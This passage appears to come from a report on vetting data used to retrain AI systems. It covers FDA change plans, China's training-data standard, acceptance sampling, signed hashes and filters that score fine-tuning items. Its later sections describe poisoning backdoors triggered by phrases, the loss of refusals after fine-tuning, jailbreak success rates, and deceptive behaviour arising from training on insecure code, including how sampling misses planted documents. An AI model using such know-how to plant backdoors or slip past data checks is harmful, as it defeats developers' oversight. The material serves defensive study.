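The figure probably understates how much retraining happens, since a manufacturer that considers a change too small for an application records it only in its own files. It also comes from a period when plans were new, so it is weak evidence of whether they encourage retraining. Still, it suggests that few manufacturers had yet gone to the regulator with the problem that advance approval was meant to solve.

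Wu and colleagues also tested models that detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On images from new sites, AUC fell by as much as 0.18. Retraining on data from the new site recovered up to 0.23, but performance at the original site then dropped significantly.

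This experiment strongly supports two of the FDA's requirements. Images from the new site could pass every quality check and still make the model worse for the original hospital's patients, so the manufacturer has to test the retrained model on data from both sites. It also has to decide in advance whether an update goes to every hospital or only to the one whose data it used. In the successful ventilator case, the manufacturer avoided this problem by installing the retrained model only at suitable sites, but it then has several versions to test and monitor.

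### Can a plan cover data nobody has seen?

One objection to approval in advance is that the manufacturer writes the retraining plan before the data exists. A reviewer who authorises retraining in 2026 can't know what the records of 2028 will contain, because patients change, hospitals buy new equipment, and doctors revise their treatments.

Defenders of the plans can reply that the reviewer approves a test and doesn't need to predict the data. If the new records are bad enough to harm the model in a way the test measures, the retrained model fails the test and the old version stays in use.

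The hiring example supports this reply. Suppose the vendor's plan required each group to supply between 40% and 60% of the applications. After the retailer deleted one group's successful applications, the batch would still satisfy this rule, because that group would supply 7,000 of the remaining 17,000, or 41%. The rule would miss the deletion because nobody foresaw that someone would remove only successful applications. But a model trained on this batch would probably rank the group's applicants much lower, and it would then fail the test of shortlisting rates and not be released.

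The reply understates how much a plan fixes in advance. A manufacturer also commits to methods of collecting and labelling data, and the ventilator manufacturer needed a new application because one of those methods changed. The test also changes over time. The FDA asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that results reflect current patients and care. The pass mark can stay the same while the test cases become harder or easier.

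Running the original device on the new cases solves part of this problem. Suppose the original scored 90% at approval, and a retrained model scores 88% on this year's patients. If the original scores only 84% on the same patients, they are harder to diagnose, and the retraining has helped. Comparing retrained models with the original also makes it harder for small losses to build up unnoticed over many updates.

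A test can't detect a harm it doesn't measure. If the vendor of the hiring system compares shortlisting rates by sex but not by age, a retrained model could reject most applicants over 55 and still pass. By asking about monitoring and previously unrecognised high-risk groups, the FDA in effect admits that some failures will appear only in use.

On balance, the defenders of advance approval are right about routine retraining, where the purpose, type of data and labelling method stay the same and the test covers the main risks. Their case is weaker when a hospital changes how it defines a disease or when a new group of patients arrives, because meeting the old pass marks may no longer show what the reviewer thought it would.

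General-purpose models are harder still, because their developer may not know the purpose either. The FDA Group describes a petition to the FDA about vision-language models, which work with both images and text. The petitioners ask whether such a model is itself a device that needs clearance if the developer sells it expecting hospitals or other institutions to fine-tune it on their own data. They also ask whether it would count as a finished device or only a component. Until the FDA answers, it is unclear whether the developer or the hospital would write the plan.

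## Checking the content of each item, and sampling when there are too many

Somebody has to check each new batch against the vetting criteria, whether a regulator approved those criteria or the developer wrote them alone. A script can check some of them, others need a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories), and the rest need a person. If the batch is too large to inspect in full, the developer can inspect a random sample and draw a conclusion about the rest.

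China has published unusually specific criteria for training data. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, so they would not apply to the retailer's hiring system, but most of the checks could be used there too. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), as TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) made it a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its translators at Georgetown University think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how fast they release new models.

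### Checks that one item can pass or fail

To check source and licence, a clerk or a script looks up where an item came from and whether the developer may use it. The State Administration for Market Regulation asks for different papers depending on how the provider got the data. Open-source data must comply with its licence, and data that the provider collected itself needs a collection record. The provider may not collect web pages whose owners have expressly forbidden it. For bought data, it needs a valid contract and must review the seller's evidence on source, quality and safety. To train on what users typed, it needs a record of their authorisation. These papers show only what the supplier claimed, so a copyrighted novel that someone uploaded under a free licence would come with a licence that looks valid.

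Format is the easiest thing to check, because the rules are exact. A script confirms that the file opens, that no field is empty and that the text fits the model's input limit, as the *CARE* pipeline did for its customer-service examples. But a record can pass these checks and still be false, such as an application marked "rejected" when the retailer hired the applicant.

Software can find much personal data, such as email addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers, by its regular pattern. Names and home addresses vary more, so they usually need a classifier, with a person to settle doubtful cases. Where the law allows personal data to be used with consent, the provider also has to match each item to a consent record. The Chinese standard, for example, requires the individual's consent for personal information and a separate consent for sensitive information. Pattern searches miss people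 whom a text identifies indirectly, such as "the only pharmacist in the village". They also miss people who can be identified only by combining records, such as one that gives a birth date and another that gives a postcode.

The State Administration for Market Regulation requires providers to filter all training data for illegal or harmful content, and suggests keywords, classifiers and spot checks by people. A reference appendix describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords. Keyword filters ignore context, so a history lesson about terrorism can trigger the same keywords as propaganda, while a misspelled insult gets through. Classifiers handle context better but also make errors. The list of what counts as harmful also depends on the country. Many regulators would recognise the discrimination and breaches of privacy on China's list, but not the violations of "socialist core values".

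Under the appendix, providers should update the keywords at least once a week. Frequent updates help catch new slang, but a document that passed in March can fail in April. A developer that wants fixed vetting criteria should at least record which version of the list it applied to each batch.

A label is the recorded right answer for an item, such as "hired". If an official record exists, a script can compare the label with it. If the label is a matter of judgement, a second person can label the item without seeing the first answer. China's standard requires different people to label and review the data. When labels are used to teach a model ordinary tasks, people inspect a sample from each batch, and the provider must redo the labels if the sample contains inaccurate ones. At least one reviewer must approve every item used to teach a model to respond safely.

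Neither method catches an accurate record of a bad decision. If a manager rejected a good candidate out of prejudice, the label "rejected" still matches the personnel file. Two reviewers who learned from the same faulty guide will also agree on the errors it taught them.

Overlap with the test set matters because a model that has trained on a test question may remember the answer, and its score then overstates how well it handles new cases. A script can check each new item on its own by comparing it with every test item. Comparing hashes finds exact copies. Comparing runs of, say, ten consecutive words also finds lightly edited copies, but a paraphrase or a translation can escape both methods. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that hashing can miss reworded items because a small change of wording gives a very different hash even when the meaning is identical. The comparison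 requires access to the test set, which a device's developers must not have under the FDA's guidance, so someone else has to run it and tell them only which items to remove.

Unlike scores that estimate how much an item would change the model being trained, these checks don't use that model, so they take little enough compute to run on large batches. Some companies that fine-tune models for customers run similar filters on the files customers upload.

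### When most flags are wrong

Suppose that 100 of the retailer's 20,000 applications contain health information, which the vetting criteria forbid, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These rates are invented and describe a fairly good classifier.

It finds 95 of the 100 bad applications. It also flags 2% of the 19,900 good ones, or 398, so only 95 of its 493 flags are right, about one in five. If the batch had 1,000 bad applications, about 71% of the flags would be right, and if it had only 10, about 2% would be. The retailer can therefore learn little about how much work the flags will cause from a vendor's claim that its filter "catches 95%".

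The flags still save a lot of time. At two minutes each, a person can review 493 applications in about 16 hours, while reading all 20,000 would take 667 hours. Deleting everything the classifier flags would be even quicker, but it would also remove 398 good applications. Those 398 are unlikely to be a random selection. Applicants who have worked in hospitals or care homes write about illness without revealing anything about their own health, and a crude classifier would remove many of their applications from the training data.

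Reviewing the flagged applications does not find the 5 that the classifier missed. A second classifier would catch nearly all of these if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, but two classifiers often fail on the same items. For example, the phrase "after my long absence in 2023" may hint at illness too faintly for either to detect. The retailer therefore knows that every application passed an imperfect check, but it cannot be sure that none contains health information.

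### Inspecting a sample

In acceptance sampling, an inspector accepts or rejects a whole batch after examining a random sample from it. The plan sets the batch size (N), the sample size (n), and the acceptance number (c). The inspector accepts the batch if the sample contains c or fewer bad items.

If the batch contains d bad items, each draw has a chance of 1 − d/N of picking a good one. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad item is therefore about

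1 − (1 − d/N)^n

The exact figure is slightly higher, because an inspector doesn't draw the same item twice. With 100 bad applications among 20,000, a sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the share of bad items in the batch when the sample is clean. If that share is p, the probability that a sample of n items is clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, which quality engineers call the rule of three. *Rules of Three and Five* (Jose, 2017) gives an example in which 30 samples without a failure put the failure rate at no more than 3/30, or 10%, with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, a clean sample of 600 applications puts the retailer's bad share at no more than 0.5%, which is still up to 100 applications.

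The rule assumes that the inspector recognises every bad item. The standards organisation ASTM (2023) publishes a formal practice for clean samples, and an earlier edition allowed for misclassification only when its rates were well understood or known. If the retailer's clerk overlooks one bad application in ten, the limit rises from 0.5% to about 0.56%. Nobody can soundly correct the limit without measuring how often the clerk overlooks bad applications.

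With an acceptance number of zero, the retailer will reject many decent batches. Suppose it could tolerate 20 bad applications in 20,000 but not 100. If it inspects 600 applications and allows no bad ones, the batch with 100 passes about 5% of the time, as intended, but the batch with 20 fails about 45% of the time. If it inspects about twice as many, 1,260, and allows two bad ones, the worse batch still passes only about 5% of the time, and the better one now passes about 87% of the time.

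Sampling works well when harm depends on the share of bad items, but poorly when a small number can cause it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 planted documents could make models of 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. A random sample of 4,000 documents has a 63% chance of including at least one of the 250 in a collection of one million, but a 1% chance in a collection of 100 million. The inspector would have to examine about 1.2 million documents to raise that 1% to 95%.

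Running a classifier over the whole collection avoids the risk that a sample misses the planted documents, but it produces an unmanageable number of false alarms. At the rates in the hiring example, it would flag about two million of the 100 million documents, and fewer than one flag in 8,000 would be correct. The classifier would also need to have learned to recognize the planted documents.

### The pass marks in China's standard

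The Chinese rules combine item-level checks with sampling. For illegal and harmful content, a provider works through four stages:

1. Before it collects data from a source, such as a web domain, a supplier or an open dataset, it inspects a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, it may not collect from that source.
2. After collection, it samples the data again. If the share is over 5%, it may not train on data from that source.
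3. It filters all the remaining data.
4. It assesses the result. People inspect at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 96% must pass. Software with keywords and classifiers checks at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must pass.

The 5% rule is a requirement in both editions. TC260 also made the sample sizes and pass marks requirements, and applied them to the training data as a whole. The State Administration for Market Regulation moved them to an appendix of reference methods and asks for separate samples of text, images, audio and video, so a provider with all four types inspects 16,000 items by hand.

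Under these pass marks, a sample of 4,000 can contain 160 bad items and still pass. Allowing for chance, the true share could then be about 4.5%, or 4.5 million of 100 million documents. If 250 of the 100 million were planted, the automated check, which examines 10 million, would include about 25 of them. The software would have to recognise those 25, and even then the data could pass, because the pass mark allows 200,000 failures. The sample gives a decent estimate of how clean the data is overall, and so of how well the filters worked, but it offers almost no protection against a small number of planted documents. For those, the standard instead requires providers to inspect the model regularly for backdoors.

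Whether a dataset reaches the 98% mark also depends on how the provider sets its classifier. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of good items would put a clean dataset at the limit, so the dataset could fail by chance. A lax classifier that flags hardly anything would pass almost any dataset. TC260 let providers do the assessment themselves, so the company that chose the classifier could benefit from a lax one. The human inspection partly guards against this.

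The rule on sources has a similar weakness, because it sets no minimum sample size. If a provider inspects only 50 pages of a website and finds two bad ones, the share is 4% and the site passes. A site where 12% of the pages are bad would yield two or fewer bad pages in such a sample about one time in 20.

The reference method is much stricter for personal data. The assessor again draws at least 4,000 items, but every item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. The acceptance number is therefore zero, meaning a single violation fails the sample. If the assessor finds no violations in 4,000 items, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the share of violations is no more than 0.075%, or up to 75,000 in 100 million documents.

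Both editions require providers to have a procedure for repeating the safety assessment after "important" updates to the model. Neither defines "important" in its list of terms, so providers face much the same uncertainty as European providers do with "substantial modification". The requirement applies even when the new data has met every criterion. China uses fixed data criteria in addition to reassessment, whereas a developer who relies on re-checking hopes to use such criteria instead of reassessment.

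### Tying the vetted batch to the training run

Even a perfect check is useless if the training program loads a different file from the one checked. After the check, a colleague may correct a typo, add late records, or start the run from an old folder.

A signed list of hashes prevents such accidents. The retailer's vetting team computes the hash of each accepted application and lists it with the application's source and check results. The team then hashes the whole list and signs that hash with a private key, a number that only the team holds. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Before training starts, the program recomputes the hashes and stops if an application is missing, extra or different. The retailer stores the signed hash with the new model so an auditor can later see which batch belongs to which version.

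*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a refinement, the Merkle tree. A program hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, represents the whole dataset. Changing any application changes the root. To prove that an application was in the batch, the retailer shows the auditor that application's hash and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For 20,000 applications that is about 15 hashes, and the auditor doesn't have to see anyone else's application. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each entry also includes the item's source, its licence and a fingerprint of its preprocessing, so nobody can later swap a licence without changing the root.

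Governments already recommend the simpler measures. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published joint guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners, announced in CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The guidance recommends hashes to detect altered data and digital signatures for revised datasets, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). Cyber Exchange's *AI Data Security* also recommends that organisations keep a signed database of where their data came from. In Europe, ETSI's formal standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires developers to supply hashes for model components and to record the web address and collection time of public training data, according to AI News.

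Even harmless changes to a file alter its hash. Converting the applications to another text encoding after the vetting would change every hash, so the team should hash the files in the exact form that the training program reads. The larger problem is that the list protects only against mistakes and outside tampering. A dishonest developer can switch off the comparison, or train on the vetted batch and then on something else, and the signed list will still look correct.

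In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) studied how a developer can convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights, a problem they called "Proof-of-Training-Data". The verifier could repeat the whole training run, but that would take as much computation as the original, and small hardware differences would still prevent an exact match.

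In their method, the developer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The hashes of the data determine the random starting weights and the order of the items. If the developer changes a single item in the declared dataset, the required order changes completely and no longer fits the checkpoints. The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it, since a model briefly predicts recent training examples better than older ones.

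In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, the new tests took about 1.3% of the computation of the original training. They could reveal that a developer had skipped part of the declared data. Undeclared data is harder to find, because the verifier doesn't have the examples needed to test the model's memory of them. Retraining a suspicious stretch of the run can expose the added data, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions go undetected, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. The developer must also trust the verifier with its data and weights, and the method doesn't work with online learning.

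*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer method that is meant to catch additions as well. It records every update of the weights in a signed chain, with a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after. Software then repeats a random 1% of the updates and checks that the results match. This is acceptance sampling applied to training steps. If a developer uses undeclared data in k updates, the chance of repeating at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 95% for 300 updates but only 1% for a single update.

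Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion weights and report near-certain detection of added, removed and swapped data when the amount was large enough for an effective poisoning attack. Their largest test run took up to 1.19 times as long as normal training. They spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random checks. A developer who concentrated it in a few updates would be harder to catch, although Souly and colleagues found that poisoning concentrated this way needs more documents to work. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the checking program, which runs on the developer's own machines. The results are promising, but they come from the method's inventors and from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

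Zero-knowledge proofs go further, because they let a developer prove a statement about data without revealing the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about either and receive answers with proofs. This would suit a hiring vendor that is not allowed to show applicants' files to outsiders. However, Liu and Sharma say such proofs are usually too slow to be practical, and cite one that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. The language model in the earlier fine-tuning example was 7,000 times larger.

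All these methods can establish which data a model trained on, but not whether the data was good. The biased batch of 17,000 applications would still get a valid signature and a valid proof. The scheme in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* can also prove that the items chosen for training stayed within quotas, such as a balance of classes or languages, but someone must first choose the right quotas.

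## Scoring each item by its likely effect on the model

Content checks look for harm that a person or a classifier could recognise in an item. But training on ordinary, harmless data can also make a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and content checks can miss this effect. Researchers have therefore tried to score each item by how it would change the model.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

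In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on widely used public datasets such as Alpaca, which consists of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after the training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

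After one pass of training on Alpaca, a set of instructions, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, another set of instructions, did somewhat less damage. Adding 500 examples of safe behaviour to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

With the same data, larger training steps and fewer examples per step generally made Llama more harmful, so a score computed from the data alone can't fully predict the result.

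In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the harmless items that most weaken a model's safety when it is fine-tuned on them. They used keywords to exclude openly harmful items from the Alpaca dataset, then picked the 100 remaining items that Llama-2-7B-Chat processed most like harmful examples. They fine-tuned the model on those items and tested it with 520 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 71% of them, compared with 13% after training on 100 random items and 66% after training on 100 openly harmful ones.

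Many of the selected items were lists or arithmetic problems. To test the effect of the format, He and colleagues took 100 random items and rewrote the answers as lists. The share of harmful answers from the trained model rose from 13% to 55.5%, although the content of the items had barely changed. One conjecture is that a refusal usually begins with words such as "I'm sorry", and a model trained on lists learns to begin with "1." instead and then goes on to answer.

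This is strong evidence that a content check can miss data that makes a model more harmful. But training five times on only 100 lists is an extreme case. Training once on all of Alpaca produced a harm rate of 34.6%, about half the rate for the selected items.

### Comparing gradients

Data attribution means estimating how much each training item contributes to a model's behaviour. Many methods start from the gradient of each item's loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the item's recorded answer, and the gradient lists how fast the loss would change as each weight alone increases.

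Let z be a training item and u an example of unwanted behaviour, such as a harmful request followed by a harmful answer. The model's weights are θ, the loss of z is ℓ(z; θ), its gradient is g(z), and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. One step of training on z moves the weights against the gradient, to θ′ = θ − η g(z). He and colleagues approximate the effect of this step on the unwanted example as

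ℓ(u; θ) − ℓ(u; θ′) ≈ η g(z) · g(u)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding up the results. If the total is positive, training on z lowers the loss on the harmful answer and makes the model more likely to give it.

Suppose a model has only two weights and the harmful answer has the gradient (2, 1). A shopping list has the gradient (3, −1), and a short poem has (−1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.01:

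- The list scores 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so training on it lowers the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.05.
- The poem scores 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, so training on it raises that loss by about 0.01.

A filter would remove the list and keep the poem.

The influence function, an older and more complete formula, also takes account of the rest of the training data:

influence(z, u) = g(u)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

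Here g(u) and g(z) are the same gradients as before, and ᵀ turns g(u) into a row so that the product is a single number. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the contribution of directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the weights in those directions would quickly raise the loss on the other training data. A positive influence again means that giving z more weight in training would make the harmful answer more likely.

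Suppose the loss in the two-weight model curves ten times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. H then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and H⁻¹ has 0.1 and 1 on its diagonal. The list now scores 2 × 0.1 × 3 + 1 × 1 × (−1) = −0.4, and the poem scores 2 × 0.1 × (−1) + 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.8. The ranking has reversed, so a filter would now remove the poem.

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute, so researchers approximate the correction or leave it out. Leaving it out is risky, as the example shows, and researchers can only find out whether the simpler ranking is good enough by running an experiment.

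He and colleagues left it out and had to make several adjustments. Scores based on raw gradients were biased towards short items, so they scaled all gradients to the same length. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, where a model usually shows whether it will refuse. Most importantly, they subtracted each item's similarity to refusals from its similarity to harmful answers. Without this subtraction, training on the 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca items did slightly more damage than training on the 100 highest-scoring ones. With it, training on the highest-scoring items produced 66.5% harmful answers, compared with 3.8% for the lowest-scoring ones.

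### Filters that compare activations

Computing a gradient for every item is slow. A faster method compares activations, the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes a text. He and colleagues also tried this method, and it produced their figure of 71%. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it ranked the items the wrong way round. Models trained on the 100 items it ranked riskiest gave harmful answers 18.3% of the time, compared with 47.3% for the 100 it ranked safest.

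Newer filters choose more carefully which activations to compare. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, proceed as follows:

1. They strengthen and weaken each layer's weights by 10% or 20% and count how often the model refuses a set of harmless questions that it is prone to refuse. The layer that changes the count most is the one they use.
2. They feed in harmful requests with harmful answers, then the same requests with refusals, and average that layer's activations for each kind.
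3. They score each training item by its similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the refusal average.
4. They remove the items with the highest scores.

The scores pick out damaging items. Training Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 riskiest Alpaca items raised its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 3.5% to 39%, compared with 18.5% after training on 1,000 random items.

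Removing such items from practical datasets helped less. Li and colleagues took 10,000 items each on programming, medicine and maths, removed the 2,000 riskiest from each, and fine-tuned three models. Compared with removing 2,000 items at random, this reduced the share of harmful answers by 0 to 6 percentage points. The largest reductions came with programming data, where Llama 3's harmful answers fell from 28% to 22%. Scores on the tasks the models were learning changed by less than one point.

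*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) compared a model's activations before and after harmless fine-tuning to explain why refusals weaken. The fine-tuned model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it had become more inclined to comply with both. The DataShield filter therefore measures how far each item pushes the model towards compliance.

They begin with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In each layer, they subtract the average activation for refusals from the average for harmful answers. The result, v, points from refusing towards complying. They use the layer in which the two kinds of answer differ most compared with the variation within each kind. An item's score is then

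score = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

where y′ is the answer in the training data, y is the answer the model would have given before training, and h is the average activation over an answer. A high score means that the training answer is much more compliant than the model's own. Generating the model's own answer to every request would take too long, so in practice they estimate h(y) from the activation at the end of the request.

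Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on samples of 10,000 items from Alpaca and from Dolly. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on all 10,000 Alpaca items raised its rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm4, another set of harmful requests, from 11% to 61.75%. Removing the 20% of items with the highest scores lowered the rate to 32.5%. Li and colleagues' filter lowered it to 39.5% in the same test. That was a much larger reduction than in their own experiments, probably because the programming, medical and maths data they used had done less harm to begin with.

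Zhang and colleagues report no scores for usefulness, which is a serious gap for this filter. In Dolly, the items it scored highest tended to have long answers to open questions or brainstorming requests, while those it scored lowest were mostly classification and extracting facts from a text. A company that uses the filter when fine-tuning a model to write well could lose the examples it most needs.

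Their results also partly support content checks. They ranked the Alpaca items with Llama Guard, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be unsafe, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 it rated most unsafe. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 40.25% of the DirectHarm4 requests, compared with 47% for DataShield's selection, 28.5% for He and colleagues' gradient method and 26.25% for random items. The gap between the classifier and DataShield was much wider on Dolly, at 40.75% against 84.75%. Some of the "harmless" data also has questionable content, such as a high-scoring item that explains how to fake a fever to stay home from school.

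A developer might want to protect behaviours other than refusal. Persona vectors, which Anthropic published in 2025, apply the same idea to character traits such as flattery. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it does not. A developer can predict which traits fine-tuning will strengthen by measuring how far the training answers lie along each vector compared with the model's own answers. The calculation has the same form as DataShield's, and it too covers only traits that someone thought to define.

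### A gradient filter for about a million items

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) returned to gradients and made them efficient enough to use on a large dataset. They applied their method, SimpleLoRIF, to Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 items.

For each item, the method computes gradients only in the last four blocks of layers and leaves out the Hessian. It compresses the gradient of each layer it uses to a 32-by-32 grid of numbers, then approximates the grid with two lists of 32, so each layer needs 64 numbers instead of 1,024. It processes 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, in the same way and groups them into clusters. Each training item's score is its similarity to the nearest cluster.

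A small model with 0.6 billion weights scored the items in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. The researchers removed the top-scoring 20% of items and trained four other models on the rest. They then attacked those models with an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded.

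| Model trained | All data | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by a content judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

The content judge was a language model that graded every item for safety. The gradient filter clearly beat it on the three small models. On the 8-billion-weight model, the gap was only 1.7 points over three training runs, small enough to be chance. The filter also lowered the success rate of a harder attack, which spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions, but only by 3 to 7 points. On every model, more than a third of those attacks still succeeded.

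Most losses in usefulness were small. The Llama 1B model's score on school maths fell from 33.4% to 32.6%, and Olmo's score on a general knowledge test fell from 14.4% to 13.6%. Several other scores rose slightly.

The filter's removals are harder to explain. It removed more items with failed computer code, simple programming tasks and word problems solved in prose, but Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns do not prove a cause. It also removed 39% of a subset called WildJailbreak, including a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography, which a filter meant to protect refusals should presumably keep. This may be because Reddy and colleagues compared items only with unsafe answers and did not subtract their similarity to safe ones, the step that He and colleagues found essential.

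### Insecure code and unrelated harm

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure computer code can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or deceiving the user. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients can be used to detect the link between the code and the later behaviour.

They took two models that had already gone wrong in this way and collected each one's harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by similarity to those answers. For a Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time, an AUC of 0.865. For a Qwen model, the AUC was 0.604, only a little better than chance.

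The result for Mistral is striking because the code and the harmful answers have almost nothing in common on the surface. However, it depends on a model that has already gone wrong. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the test on the version of Mistral not yet trained on the insecure code, the AUC was 0.431, slightly worse than chance. The method could therefore help an investigator trace a failure to its source, but it would not have warned a developer who scored the code before training.

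### Why a score makes a poor fixed criterion

Using these scores as vetting criteria raises several problems, some of which their inventors concede.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their filter is only as good as its reference set. All of these filters need examples of the harm they are meant to catch. A hiring vendor worried about unfair rankings would need a set of unfair rankings, and experiments on refusals don't show that the method would work for rankings. Reddy and colleagues likewise tried only one reference set, and they didn't test a specific harm such as flattery.

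Zhang and colleagues concede that their method needs access to the model's weights, which a retailer doesn't have if it fine-tunes a model through a supplier's online service. The supplier could do the scoring, or the retailer could use a public model as a stand-in. Stand-ins have worked when the concern is a general loss of refusals. Reddy and colleagues scored the data with a small Qwen model and made Llama and Olmo models safer. With insecure code, the stand-in could fail badly. When they used the misaligned Qwen model to compare the code with harmful answers from the misaligned Mistral model, the AUC fell to 0.247, so secure code usually scored higher than insecure code.

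Filtering also cannot fully prevent the loss of safety, according to Li and colleagues, who suggest combining it with safer training methods. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, 12.75% of Llama 3's answers were harmful before fine-tuning, and 60% were harmful after fine-tuning on filtered data from Dolly. Even an accurate score for every item would not show whether the data is safe as a whole, because the effects of single items do not simply add up.

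The filters also rank items instead of passing or failing them. Removing the top 20% discards a fifth of even a perfect batch, and whether an item stays depends on what else is in the batch, so the filters don't assess each item independently. A fixed cut-off would avoid that, but someone has to choose it. Reddy and colleagues varied the share of training data they removed for their Llama 1B model. Attack success fell from 38% to 30.3% as they removed up to 20%, then rose to 39% when they removed 40%. They had to train and attack a model at each setting to learn this.

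The most basic difficulty is that an item's score depends on the model as well as the item. Retraining changes the model's weights, and therefore its gradients and activations. Suppose that after a year's retraining the harmful answer in the two-weight example has the gradient (1, 4) instead of (2, 1), while the gradients of the list and the poem stay the same. The list's simple score changes from 5 to −1 and the poem's from −1 to 3. The list, which failed last year, would now pass even though its text is unchanged.

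A developer can freeze the scoring model, the reference set and the cut-off at approval. The same item then always gets the same verdict, and an auditor can repeat the calculation. But the score estimates the item's effect on the approved baseline, while the data is being added to a later version. The success of small stand-in models suggests that a frozen score could remain useful for some time as a warning about weakened refusals. To find out when it has stopped working, the developer would have to fine-tune the current model on items with high and low scores and compare the results.

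## Why a batch can fail when every item passes

The main weakness of item-level checks would remain even with better classifiers and scores. If a check judged every application correctly, the retailer could still assemble a bad batch from good applications, because the check does not limit which applications go in together or how many times each one appears.

### The recombination argument

Let A be the set of all items that meet the vetting criteria. An item-level check admits a batch exactly when every item in it belongs to A. If the check admits a batch, it must therefore also admit:

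- any part of the batch, since deleting items can't bring in one from outside A
- the same batch with some items copied any number of times
- any mixture of the batch with another admitted batch.

Some requirements apply to a whole batch, such as "both groups have similar hiring rates". If deleting or copying items can turn a batch that meets the requirement into one that doesn't, no item-level check can enforce it, because a check that passes every item in the first batch also passes every item in the second.

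An item-level check can enforce a requirement if and only if a batch passes whenever every item would pass alone and fails whenever any item would fail alone. "No health information" fits this description, but "a hiring rate between 25% and 35%" does not. A single application has a hiring rate of either 0% or 100%, so every application would fail alone, even in a batch that passes.

Stricter vetting criteria sometimes help. For example, a ban on postcodes would make it harder to identify people by combining records, but would also exclude some useful data. No stricter rule works for the hiring rate, because any rule that admits even one application also admits a batch containing only that application.

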